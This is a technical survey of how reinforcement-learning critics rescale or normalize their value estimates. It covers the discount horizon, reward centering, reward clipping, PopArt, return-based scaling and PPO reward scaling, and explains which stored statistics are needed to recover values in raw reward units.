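# Value rescaling and normalization in reinforcement-learning critics, and how to recover comparable values

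## What a critic's number measures and how the discount sets its size

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then enters a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Much of the work described below uses Atari video games as a testbed. In these games, the agent observes the screen image, its actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the change in the game score.

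A good move may lead to reward only much later, so an agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ = 1 all rewards count equally. Most agents use a γ a little below 1.

The return can't be known in advance, because the environment and the policy may both be random. The critic is the network, or the part of a network, that predicts the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action. The expected return is an average over possible outcomes. If an episode is equally likely to return 0 or 1000, the correct prediction is 500, even though no single episode returns 500. Some writers use "critic" only when the agent also trains a second network, the actor, to choose actions. Here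 the word also covers the deep Q-network (DQN) that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained to play seven Atari games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. DQN takes the action with the highest predicted return instead of using an actor.

A critic's head is the last layer or layers, which turn its internal features into output. DQN has a simple head with one linear output for each legal action (4 to 18, depending on the game), and each output is itself the value estimate. In many later agents, the head's output needs a further computation, called the readout, to become an estimate in raw units. Raw units are the units of the environment's reward before any clipping, scaling or transform.

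Training pushes the critic's prediction towards a target. In DQN the target is the reward alone if the game ends at that step; otherwise it is the reward plus γ times the critic's highest prediction at the next state. Building a target partly from the critic's own later prediction is called bootstrapping, and the difference between target and prediction is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. Mnih and colleagues point out that these targets depend on the network's weights, whereas the targets in supervised learning are fixed before training starts. A designer therefore can't measure and standardise them beforehand. Their size depends on the rewards, how well the agent plays, and γ.

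### The factor 1/(1−γ)

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The return is G = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γG = G − 1, and G = 1/(1−γ). This number, the effective horizon, is 100 at γ = 0.99, about 333 at γ = 0.997 and 1000 at γ = 0.999.

All three discounts are used in practice. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) gives 0.997 as the default for R2D2, a distributed Atari agent with a recurrent network. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) uses 0.999 instead of 0.99 to make the planning horizon ten times longer, which can also make the values a critic must learn ten times larger.

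The return often falls short of 1/(1−γ), because that formula assumes a reward of 1 at every step forever. If an episode gives a reward of 1 per step and ends after L steps, the return from its start is (1−γ^L)/(1−γ). If the only reward is a single 1, k steps away, the return is γ^k, which never exceeds 1 whatever the discount.

| What the task pays | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.997 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
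| 1 per step for ever | 100 | 333 | 1000 |
| 1 per step for 100 steps | 63.4 | 86.5 | 95.2 |
| a single 1, 100 steps away | 0.366 | 0.740 | 0.905 |

Raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the value in the first row by 10, the second by 1.5 and the third by about 2.5. A critic with the higher discount can still output smaller numbers than one with the lower discount. For example, the short episode has a value of 95.2 at 0.999, while the endless task has a value of 100 at 0.99. Dividing every critic's output by its effective horizon would therefore be right for the first row but badly wrong for the third. Schaul and colleagues reject this division as a way to scale errors during training for a related reason. The largest possible error grows with the horizon, but the typical error is often much smaller, so the division can be "overly conservative".

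The same formula is why adding a constant to the reward matters so much. Adding c to every reward doesn't change the variance of the rewards, but it raises the value of every state in an endless task by c/(1−γ). In an episode, it raises the value by c(1−γ^L)/(1−γ), where L is now the number of steps left. That amount differs from state to state, so the critic has to estimate when the episode will end. Schaul and colleagues list this as a separate learning burden, which can dominate the rest of the problem if c is large.

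### The offset and the differences between states

For tasks that go on for ever there is an exact account of where the size comes from. Fix a policy π, and let r(π) be its average reward per step in the long run. Provided that this average does not depend on the starting state, the value of a state s splits into three parts:

v(s) = r(π)/(1−γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s)

This is the Laurent-series decomposition, which goes back to David Blackwell's 1962 work. The first term, the offset, is the same in every state. The second term, the differential value ṽ(s), is how much better or worse than average it is to start from s, and it does not depend on γ. The third term is an error that goes to zero as γ goes to one.

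*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the split with a cycle of three states, A → B → C → A. The reward is 3 for leaving A and 0 for the other two moves, so the average reward is 1 per step. Starting from A, the agent receives 3 immediately and again every three steps, so v(A) = 3/(1−γ³). State C is one step before A, so v(C) = γv(A), and B is two steps before A, so v(B) = γ²v(A).

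| State | Value, γ = 0.9 | Value, γ = 0.99 | Less offset, γ = 0.9 | Less offset, γ = 0.99 | Differential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.07 | 101.01 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1 |
| B | 8.97 | 98.99 | −1.03 | −1.01 | −1 |
| C | 9.96 | 99.99 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0 |

(These are the figures as Naik and colleagues print them. Exact arithmetic gives 99.00 and 100.00 for B and C at γ = 0.99, a difference that matters to nothing here.)

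Bootstrapping gives the same value for A at γ = 0.9, since the target is the reward of 3 plus 0.9 × 8.97, or 11.07. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the offset in the critic's output from 10 to 100, but the gap between A and B barely changes, going from 2.10 to 2.01. Only the differences between states or actions affect which action is best.

The differential value in the last column is usually defined as the sum of all future rewards after subtracting the average reward from each. Because the cycle is perfectly regular, the running sum from A repeats 2, 1, 0 forever and never converges. Its running average does converge to 1, and the centred discounted value also approaches 1 as γ tends to 1. It is therefore safer to think of the differential value as the limit of the discounted value, with the offset removed, as γ tends to 1.

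The offset causes problems when the critic only approximates the values. If a network gets each value right to within 1 percent, the error on state A at γ = 0.9 is about 0.1, which is small compared with the gap of 1.1 between A and C. At γ = 0.99, the same relative error is about 1.0, as large as the gap. The critic could therefore have a small percentage error and still rank the states wrongly. Subtracting the offset from the targets would help, but dividing them all by 10 would not, because the gaps would shrink along with the offset.

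### Reward centering

Naik and colleagues build their method on that subtraction. The agent keeps an estimate R̄ of its average reward and subtracts it from every reward before computing the target. If the estimate is right, the offset disappears and the critic learns only the centred values, labelled "less offset" in the table above. The simplest estimate is a running average, which moves R̄ by a small fraction of R − R̄ after each new reward R.

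The first experiment tested prediction alone, in a row of seven states. Stepping off the right end gives a reward of 7, stepping off the left end gives 1, and both lead back to the middle. Every other move gives 0. Under a policy that goes left or right with equal chance, the average reward is 0.25. The experiment compared four learners over 50 runs of 50,000 steps: one without centering, one given the true average of 0.25, one with the running average, and one with a subtler estimate described below. The uncentered learner started with an error about as large as the offset, which is 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and 25 at γ = 0.99. It eventually matched the accuracy of the learner given the true average, but took much longer. The learner with the running average reduced its error far sooner than the uncentered learner but finished with a slightly higher error, because its estimate of the average kept changing.

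When the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy collected (off-policy learning), the running average converges to the average reward of the policy that collected the data. With a data-collecting policy that went right 70 percent of the time, the estimate settled near 0.5, while the correct average for the policy being learned was 0.25. An error of k in the average reward leaves an offset of size k/(1−γ) in the values, so at γ = 0.99 an excess of 0.25 leaves an offset of −25, which is as large as the one centering was meant to remove, with the opposite sign. Value-based centering moves R̄ by a fraction of the TD error instead of a fraction of R − R̄, and its estimate came much closer to 0.25.

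For control, where the agent also has to choose its actions, Naik and colleagues used a queueing problem. Jobs of four priorities arrive at a set of servers, and the agent earns a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for accepting a job and nothing for rejecting it. They recorded the highest action value in the states that Q-learning, the algorithm underlying DQN, visited in the last tenth of training. The fourth column below is calculated from their figures in the second.

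| γ | Learned value without centering | With centering | Uncentred value × (1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.78 | 0.17 | 2.39 |
| 0.8 | 12.95 | 0.17 | 2.59 |
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 | 2.66 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 | 2.68 |
| 0.999 | 1434.47 | 0.51 | 1.43 |

In the first four rows, the uncentred values are closely proportional to 1/(1−γ), with an implied average reward of about 2.6. The value in the last row is nearly half below what this scaling predicts. Part of the shortfall may come from a worse policy, since uncentred Q-learning performed worse at large discount factors, and part probably comes from unfinished learning. With a constant reward of 1, a critic that starts at zero and bootstraps outputs (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) after n full rounds of updates. At γ = 0.999, its output is only 632 after a thousand rounds and eventually approaches 1000. The size of a real critic's output therefore depends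 on how long it has trained as well as on its discount.

With centering, the learner continued to perform well in the queueing problem as γ increased to 1. Adding a constant to every reward also didn't affect its performance, but substantially changed the behaviour of the learner without centering. In Catch, a game about catching falling fruit, a linear critic without centering performed well even at large discount factors, but no longer did once the experimenters subtracted 2 from every reward.

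Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, repeated these tests on larger problems. They ran five standard deep algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and DQN) on 15 simulated-robot tasks and six Atari games, all altered so that the stream of reward never ends. They measured changes in reward rate relative to a random policy, so a loss of 100 percent means performing no better than random. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the performance of the four robot-control algorithms by 42 to 75 percent on the Humanoid task with predefined resets, and usually by rather less on other tasks. Adding 100 to every reward did far more harm. At γ = 0.99 that shift adds 10,000 to every value, and losses across the five tasks with predefined resets ranged from 21 to 137 percent.

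Value-based centering completely removed the harm from added constants. It also raised the reward rate on the original tasks, by an average of 51 percent for DDPG, 22 for TD3, 158 for SAC and 9 for PPO on the robots, and by 11 percent for DQN on Atari. The SAC average is suspect because nearly all of it comes from a 2273 percent gain on one swimming task. Without that task, the average is 7 percent. The results for large discount factors were also less favorable than in the preceding study. Centering greatly reduced the loss in performance as γ approached 1, but performance still declined in many tasks. Either the offset is not the only difficulty with a long horizon, or the method does not remove all of it. Wan and colleagues show that even in the tabular case, where the critic is a table with one entry per state, value-based centering removes a large part of the offset but not all of it.

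The choice of TD error might also explain worse results in deep networks. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, observe that the TD error has two definitions: the target minus the prediction, and the change in the prediction after an update, divided by the step size. The two are equal in a table but differ in a network, where one update changes many predictions at once. The convergence proof for value-based centering relies on the second definition, but the deep implementations used the first. In the Atari game Breakout, a closely related algorithm's estimate of the average reward could diverge under the first definition, and using the second mitigated the problem. For reward centering itself, which they tried on Pong, both versions were stable and the second scored better. This evidence covers only one game per algorithm, so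 it identifies only a possible cause.

*ReBound* (2026) applies this method in robotics, to learning to drive without resetting the car after a collision. It subtracts a baseline from each reward because values share a large common component when γ is near 1. When one transition spans L steps, it subtracts the baseline multiplied by (1−γ^L)/(1−γ), the same factor given above for short episodes.

Centring rewards doesn't carry over to episodic tasks. Naik and colleagues give the example of a maze with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. The average reward is −1, so the centred rewards are all zero and every policy becomes equally good. Atari games are normally episodic too, which is one reason the designers of Atari agents looked for other remedies.

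### Why designers rescale, and what clipping costs

Centering also doesn't change the scale of the rewards. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), high scores in Atari range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Researchers want one agent to learn all the games with one set of hyperparameters (the settings a designer chooses before training, such as the step size).

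Large targets disrupt training by enlarging the gradients. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain how in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, which introduced the PopArt normalization method. Suppose the last layer computes W·h + b, where h is the features from the layers below. If all targets double, the errors double, and so does the update to W, which is appropriate because W must end up twice as large. But the update to the lower layers is proportional to the error multiplied by W. Both have doubled, so this update quadruples, even though the larger targets don't require it. Similarly, if a longer discount raises values tenfold, the lower layers' updates could grow a hundredfold under plain gradient descent. Optimisers that adapt the step size to recent gradients offset some of this growth, and errors need not grow as fast as values.

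Van Hasselt and colleagues measured gradient sizes for Double DQN on 57 games with the true rewards. Across the middle 95 percent of games, gradient sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude, too wide a range for any single step size. Schaul and colleagues found that losses differ by up to ten orders of magnitude between games and can also rise or fall substantially within a single training run. A similar problem occurs when training language models with the PPO algorithm. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports that the noise in returns varies between prompts in a batch. It divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of that prompt's returns so that noisy prompts do not dominate the gradient.

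Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards when training the original DQN, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 and leaving zeros unchanged. This limits the size of the errors and allows the same step size to be used for several games. It also bounds the values, because returns from rewards between −1 and 1 must stay within ±1/(1−γ), or ±100 at γ = 0.99. Clipping reduced the spread of gradients across the 57 games to a little under four orders of magnitude, but it doesn't remove differences in how often games give rewards.

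Mnih and colleagues, who clipped rewards to train DQN, acknowledged that clipping prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1600 points, but clipping reduces its reward to 1, the same as a pellet's. The clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts, while an agent trained on true rewards with PopArt learned to hunt them. True rewards did not always lead to higher scores, however. In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent headed straight for the mothership, which is worth many points but ends the level, while the clipped agent shot at everything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed this partly to the discount of 0.99, which made both agents look only a dozen or so seconds ahead.

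Unlike the other schemes in this report, reward clipping discards information needed to recover the original values. A critic trained on clipped rewards estimates the discounted number of rewarding events minus the discounted number of punishing ones. In Pac-Man, for example, a ghost and a pellet are worth different numbers of points, but clipping turns both rewards into 1. No formula can therefore convert the critic's output back to points, even if the critic estimates clipped returns accurately.

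The alternatives keep the true rewards and change the numbers that the network outputs. They differ in where they store the information needed to recover the original values. In the cycle, state A has a value of 101.01 at γ = 0.99. One approach normalizes the targets using stored statistics. With a stored mean of 100 and a stored scale of 1, the head outputs 1.01, which can't be interpreted without those two numbers, and they change during training. Another approach passes the targets through a fixed function, which is defined in the source code. If the function is ln(x + 1), the head outputs 4.63. A third has the head spread probability over fixed bins. With neighbouring bins at 100 and 110, it might output weights of 0.899 and 0.101, which mean nothing without the bin positions. Agents also combine these approaches. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) divides each task's returns by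 a factor proportional to the largest absolute return so far, both to keep tasks on a similar scale and to fit the returns within a bounded set of bins. Recovering the original values from that critic therefore requires both the bin positions and the task's stored factor.

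## Normalizing targets with running statistics: PopArt and related methods

PopArt, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets", trains the critic's head on targets shifted by a running mean and scaled by a running standard deviation. Rescaling keeps the training errors at a similar size whatever the scale of the rewards. But each time the stored mean or scale changes, the same head output converts to a different raw value in every state, including states whose values were already right. To preserve the raw values, PopArt adjusts the last layer to cancel this change.

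### One update, step by step

The head computes n(s) = W·h(s) + b from the features h(s), and the readout is v(s) = σ·n(s) + μ. Besides μ, the agent stores ν, a running average of the squared targets. When a new target Y arrives in raw units, van Hasselt and colleagues update the critic as follows:

1. Update the statistics: μ_new = (1−β)μ + βY and ν_new = (1−β)ν + βY².
2. Form the scale: σ_new = √(ν_new − μ_new²).
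3. Correct the last layer: W_new = (σ/σ_new)W and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.
4. Take a gradient step that moves the corrected output towards (Y − μ_new)/σ_new.

The constant β sets how quickly old targets lose weight in the running statistics. At β = 10⁻⁴, a target's weight falls to about a third of its initial value after 10,000 further updates. To bootstrap, the agent converts its prediction for the next state to raw units with the readout, multiplies by γ, adds the reward, and then normalizes the result.

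The proof that step 3 leaves the raw outputs alone takes two lines:

σ_new(W_new·h + b_new) + μ_new = (σW·h + σb + μ − μ_new) + μ_new
= σ(W·h + b) + μ

This result does not depend on the features, so it holds in every state and for any new statistics with σ_new > 0. It requires a linear last layer, but a designer can add one to any network.

When the return is 0 or 1000 with equal probability, the running mean μ and standard deviation σ both settle near 500. The normalized targets are then about −1 and +1, which average to 0, and the readout σ · 0 + μ converts that average back to 500.

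Updating the statistics with the new target before the gradient step also limits how large the normalized target can be. Suppose a critic's targets have all been zero for a long time and the next one is 1000. At β = 10⁻⁴, μ rises to 0.1 and ν to 100, so σ is about 10 and the normalized target is about 100. A first nonzero target of one million would also normalize to about 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove, without any assumption about the rewards, that normalized targets stay within ±√((1−β)/β), which is just under 100 for this β.

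The scale σ falls much more slowly than it rises. One large target raises it at once, but it can fall only as fast as ν decays. If σ starts at 1 and the true spread is 0.001, ν has to shrink a millionfold, which takes about 138,000 updates at β = 10⁻⁴. In an appendix, van Hasselt and colleagues remove the effect of the arbitrary starting values by using the step size β/(1−(1−β)^t) at update t. *Randomized Advantage Transformation (RAT)* (2026), a policy-training method that normalizes its critic's targets with PopArt, makes an equivalent correction and presents it as a small improvement of its own. Its statistics use a decay of 0.99999 per update (β = 10⁻⁵), so without the correction, bad starting values would affect them for a long time.

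*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in performance. It trained A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on the game Catch with all rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1000. Each score below comes from 12 runs, and random play scores close to zero.

| Reward multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
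| 1000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt helped the agent when rewards were too large but not when they were too small. A fully scale-free learner would have scored the same in all three rows. Either a slow fall of σ from its starting value or a lower limit on σ would produce this pattern, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

### Where the discount goes

We apply PopArt to the three-state cycle, assuming that the targets are the exact values and that the agent visits the three states equally often.

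| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 10 | 100 |
| σ | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Head output in A | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Head output in B | −1.20 | −1.22 |
| Head output in C | −0.04 | −0.004 |

The raw value of A is 11.07 at the lower discount and 101.01 at the higher one, but the head's output hardly changes because almost all of the difference is in μ. In continuing tasks generally, the offset is also the average value over the states the agent visits, so μ converges to it once the critic has learned. In this example, as γ approaches 1, μ grows without limit while σ tends to 0.816 and the output for A tends to 1.225. The two heads' outputs alone are therefore not enough to tell which critic has the longer horizon.

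Changing the discount can change σ and the normalized output as well as μ. In the episode with a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps, if every step is visited equally often, γ = 0.99 gives μ = 37.2, σ = 18.1 and an output of 1.45 for the first state. With γ = 0.999, μ is 48.9, σ is 27.5 and the output is 1.69.

PopArt's treatment of the offset looks like reward centering, but the raw values that the critic must learn stay the same. This matters for the speed of learning. According to a further proof by van Hasselt and colleagues, PopArt under plain gradient descent is equivalent to an ordinary critic with raw outputs whose lower-layer updates are smaller by a factor of σ². That cures the quadrupling of lower-layer updates described above. The last layer, however, learns at its ordinary speed, so a critic that starts with predictions of zero must still work its way up to an offset of 100 or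 1000. A change in μ can't provide a shortcut, because step 3 cancels its effect on the raw predictions. (The equivalence fails for optimisers such as Adam, which set the step size for each weight from its recent gradients.)

Schaul and colleagues observed this climb in Skiing, an Atari game with a large negative reward at every step. An ordinary critic starting near zero needed about 500 million frames before its average value was accurate. Initializing the last layer's bias to the average return removed the delay, and the agent passed human level within two billion frames. They describe this single-game experiment as preliminary.

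### Normalizing without the correction

Some agents normalize the critic's targets but don't adjust the last layer when the statistics change. The raw value is still σ·n + μ, but it jumps whenever σ or μ does. If an unusual batch moves μ from 100 to 101 in the cycle at γ = 0.99, every raw value rises by 1, which is as large as the gap between A and C. Further training then has to correct the error.

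Van Hasselt and colleagues compared plain gradient descent, normalization alone and PopArt on a toy problem in which a small network reads a binary number and outputs its value. Nearly all the inputs lay between 0 and 1023, but every thousandth was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small step size to remain stable on the outliers and barely improved between them. Normalization alone allowed a step size ten times larger, but the error on ordinary inputs rose sharply after each outlier because the new statistics had changed all the outputs. PopArt used the same larger step size without these jumps in error. It worked best with very fast statistics (β ≈ 0.3), whereas normalization alone worked best at β = 10⁻⁴. A critic without PopArt's correction can therefore still learn if its statistics change slowly, but it then loses much of the protection against sudden large targets.

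### Atari with the true rewards

The main experiment used Double DQN, a version of DQN that chooses the next action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained it on 57 Atari games with a discount of 0.99, once with clipped rewards and once with true rewards plus PopArt. With PopArt, typical gradient sizes for 95 percent of the games spanned less than two orders of magnitude, roughly 1 to 20, compared with almost four under clipping.

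The effect on scores was less clear-cut. PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100 percent, the median difference was +0.4 percent and the mean was +34 percent. The mean is much higher because of a few very large gains, in games such as Gopher and Centipede. Scores in Video Pinball and Star Gunner got considerably worse. These results support van Hasselt and colleagues' modest claim that an agent can drop clipping without losing performance overall. Without clipping, the readout gives values in game points.

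### Separate statistics for each task

A network that learns many games needs more than one pair of statistics. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one agent on all 57 Atari games at once. They built on IMPALA, a distributed actor-critic agent in which many copies of the current policy collect experience for one central learner. The critic has one output per game, each with its own μᵢ and σᵢ. Experience from game i updates only that output and its statistics. The actor does not receive the game's index, so it must recognise the game from the screen. The critic is used only to compute the actor's updates, so the actor can run without it after training.

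Those updates also need rescaling. An actor learns from the advantage, the amount by which the return after an action exceeds the critic's prediction. Left in raw units, advantages from high-scoring games would dominate the shared actor. Hessel and colleagues therefore use

(G − μᵢ)/σᵢ − nᵢ(s) = (G − vᵢ(s))/σᵢ

so that an action that beats the prediction by one standard deviation counts equally in every game.

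Hessel and colleagues set β to 3×10⁻⁴ without tuning it and kept σ between 0.0001 and one million. They also took the gradient step before updating the statistics, reversing the original order. Van Hasselt's bound does not cover this reversed order. With σ at its minimum of 0.0001, a first return of 1000 would normalize to ten million. Gradient clipping, which the Atari agent also used, would limit the resulting update, and Hessel and colleagues found no need for the original order.

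The meaning of σ also depends on how the targets are averaged. Hessel and colleagues average the targets within each 100-step stretch of play, then update the statistics once. If that average goes into the formulas for both μ and ν, as their description suggests, σ measures the spread between stretch averages instead of between individual targets. In the three-state cycle, a stretch of 100 steps contains 33 full rounds and one extra step, so nearly all of the variation averages out. At γ = 0.9, σ would be 0.0086 instead of 0.86, and the head's output for A would be about 125 instead of 1.25. Both versions would be called PopArt, and each would give the correct value of 11.07 with its own statistics.

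The benefits were much larger than in the single-game experiment. The Atari columns below show median scores across games relative to a human. The last column shows the mean score across 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, with each task's score capped at 100 percent.

| Agent | Atari, clipped | Atari, true rewards | DeepMind Lab, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% | 58.4% |
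| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% | 72.8% |

(The text of the paper gives 101 percent for the true rewards, where its table of results has 107.0.)

Without PopArt, the agent learned nothing on at least half the games when trained on unclipped rewards. PopArt also nearly doubled the score with clipped rewards. Even with clipping, games differ in how often they give rewards and in how well the agent plays them. Hessel and colleagues also trained an agent with one output per game but no normalization, to check whether the extra outputs explained the improvement. It did slightly worse than plain IMPALA.

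The stored means differ widely between games. In Crazy Climber μ rose above 2,500, while in Bowling it never exceeded 15. A head output of 0 corresponds to the average target in its game, so it can stand for thousands of points in one game and a dozen in another. Ranking states from different games by their normalized outputs would order them by how far each is above its own game's average, relative to that game's spread, which may be useful but is different from ordering them by value.

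Separate statistics are still in use, for example in *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains simulated vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together from scratch, without recordings of human driving. The three kinds of road user share the layers that process the scene, but each has its own value head and PopArt statistics. The statistics use a decay of 0.9997 per time step, and the code corrects the last layer whenever they change. Undoing PopArt gives a value in units of that agent's own reward, but the reward weights vary. For each vehicle in each episode, the simulator draws a collision penalty between 2 and 4; for pedestrians the range is 0.5 to 2. Two vehicles with the same raw value may therefore be facing different risks.

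Normalization doesn't help when a critic's input doesn't show which of several environments it is in, because the critic's best prediction is then an average over them. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. Suppose half the levels of a game always return 0, the other half always return 1000, and the opening screen looks the same in all of them. At that screen, the critic outputs a normalized 0, which the readout converts to 500, the wrong value for every level. Liu and colleagues gave the critic, but not the actor, the index of the current level. With one critic output per level, the aggregate score on unseen levels of 16 Procgen games, which have procedurally generated levels, rose by 40.8 percent.

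In the Atari experiment, by contrast, separate outputs without normalization brought no gain. The likely reason is that a network can recognise an Atari game from its screen, so the obstacle was scale rather than ambiguity. Liu and colleagues regard normalization and an index for the critic as complementary. Stored statistics can undo a change of scale in a trained critic's values, but they can't separate values that the critic has averaged.

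### Scaling the error instead of the target

Schaul and colleagues leave the targets and outputs in raw units and divide only the TD error by a scale σ:

σ² = V[R] + V[γ]·E[G²]

Here V is variance, E is the average, R is the reward and G is the return. The formula approximates the variance of TD errors early in training. It comes from writing the error as R + γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s) and V(s′) are value estimates, treating its parts as roughly independent, replacing the still unlearned values with returns, and dropping the small terms.

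In most agents, γ is constant except at the last step of an episode, where it is effectively zero because nothing follows. For episodes of T steps with γ close to 1, its variance V[γ] is therefore about 1/T. The second term accounts for the jump in the target at the end of an episode, when the target no longer includes any future value.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and pays 0 or 1000 at the end, with no discounting before then. V[R] is 4,975, V[γ] is 0.0099 and E[G²] is 500,000, which gives a σ of about 100. PopArt's σ would be 500 if its targets were complete returns. The figure here is lower because most steps in such an episode bring no surprise. In a task that never ends, V[γ] is zero and σ² reduces to V[R], provided the returns stay bounded. For the three-state cycle, this gives σ = 1.41 at any discount. State A still has an output of 11.07 or 101.01, depending on the discount,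 so the head's output still includes both the offset and the effect of the discount.

The experiments used R2D2 on 57 Atari games, with one run per game. For a critic with a single head, return-based scaling did not meaningfully change the scores, probably because the Adam optimiser already compensated for most of the variation in scale. Scaling each head separately brought a large improvement when one network had ten heads, one for each combination of five discounts from 0 to 1 with clipped or true rewards. Without scaling, the losses typically differed by a factor of about 100 between discounts, and heads with long horizons and true rewards dominated the training. PopArt did almost as well as return-based scaling on some measures, but its median score was much lower.

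That comparison is not entirely fair to PopArt, since Schaul and colleagues ran it with untuned default settings of β = 0.001 and σ between 0.001 and 1000. In the game Asterix, the score counter resets at one million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's scale jumped at each reset and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed, whereas return-based scaling, which uses statistics over all the data since the start of training, stayed stable. Schaul and colleagues attribute the collapses to how quickly PopArt adapts, but the upper limit on σ may also have contributed. In theory, normalized targets stay within about ±32 at β = 0.001, but with σ capped at 1000, a target of −1,000,000 normalizes to roughly −1,000.

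### Dividing the rewards

PPO implementations commonly rescale rewards before learning from them. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) describes the procedure. The program keeps a running sum R_t = γR_{t−1} + r_t, tracks the standard deviation S of this sum over time, and divides each reward r_t by S without subtracting a mean. Unlike a return, the sum is over past rewards rather than future ones, but the two have a similar spread in a steady task.

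In the three-state cycle, S equals PopArt's σ once the sum has settled, at 0.86 for γ = 0.9 and 0.82 for γ = 0.99. The critic's outputs are quite different from PopArt's, however, because dividing by S leaves the offset in place. State A's output is 12.9 at γ = 0.9 and 123 at γ = 0.99. Multiplying the outputs by S returns them to raw units.

That works only if S has been nearly constant for a long time. While S is still changing, a target may combine rewards divided by different values of S, so no single factor converts it back. Reward scaling also has no equivalent of PopArt's correction, so if S doubles, all the correct outputs halve and the critic has to learn this from new data.

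Evidence is mixed on whether the running deviation is needed. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that reward scaling more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated-robot tasks, but that multiplying by a well-chosen constant worked equally well. Its tentative explanation is that rewards should match the size of the untrained critic's outputs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that learning curves for language models looked the same with and without the running version. An advantage of a constant factor, where it suffices, is that the designer can record it once and always undo it.

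*HEPPO-GAE* (2025), a version of PPO for specialised hardware, standardizes each reward using the running mean m and standard deviation d of all past rewards. This keeps the rewards in a predictable range so that the hardware can store them with few bits. Subtracting m removes the offset, as in reward centering, so in a continuing task the raw value is d times the critic's output plus m/(1−γ). In an episode with L steps left, the last term becomes m(1−γ^L)/(1−γ). If L is unknown, m and d are not enough to recover the raw value.

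Recovery is also impossible when the scale changes with every batch and is not recorded. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reuses the critic from PPO training to guide a language model's text generation by tree search. The search would normally add a step's reward to the value of the text that follows. Some PPO programs, however, divide the rewards in each training batch by that batch's standard deviation. The critic's scale is then unknown when the search runs, so its output can't be meaningfully added to a raw reward, and the method uses the value alone instead. Programs that fix the mean and standard deviation before PPO begins avoid this problem.

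### Saving and restoring the statistics

A file containing only the network's weights is thus an incomplete record of most of these critics. The table lists what else to keep.

| Scheme | Converting the head's output x | To resume training, also save |
|---|---|---|
| PopArt | σx + μ, with the statistics of the right task | ν, β, the limits on σ, and the update count if β depends on it |
| Return-based scaling | x is already in raw units | the estimates of V[R], V[γ] and E[G²] |
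| Rewards divided by S | Sx, if S was stable | the data behind S and the current running sum |
| Rewards standardized by m and d | dx + m/(1−γ) in a continuing task | the reward count and the data behind m and d |

PopArt's μ and σ must come from the same point in training as the weights. If someone loads the finished critic for the cycle at γ = 0.99 with earlier statistics, from when μ was 63 and σ was already 0.82, the readout for A is 64 instead of 101. The values of all three states are too low by the same amount, so their order and the gaps between them are still correct. A wrong σ stretches or shrinks the gaps but doesn't change the order. An agent that picks the action with the highest value will play as well as before, so the mistake can go unnoticed until someone compares its values with actual returns or with another critic. In a multi-task agent the errors differ between tasks,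 and they can be large, because in some Atari games the statistics changed by several orders of magnitude during training.

Resuming training with the wrong statistics does more harm. If the program restarts with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the raw prediction for A drops from 101 to 1.2, and the critic bootstraps from such wrong predictions. PopArt's correction can't repair this, because it preserves whatever raw outputs the mismatched weights and statistics produce. DQN-style agents bootstrap from an older copy of the network, which also needs statistics that match its weights. These are the statistics from the time of copying, unless the program applies each later correction to both networks.

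If a critic will not train further, its last layer can absorb the normalization statistics. Setting μ_new = 0 and σ_new = 1 in the correction formulas gives W_raw = σW and b_raw = σb + μ. With these parameters, the critic outputs raw values directly, and the file no longer depends on separate statistics.

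## The square-root transform in R2D2 and Agent57

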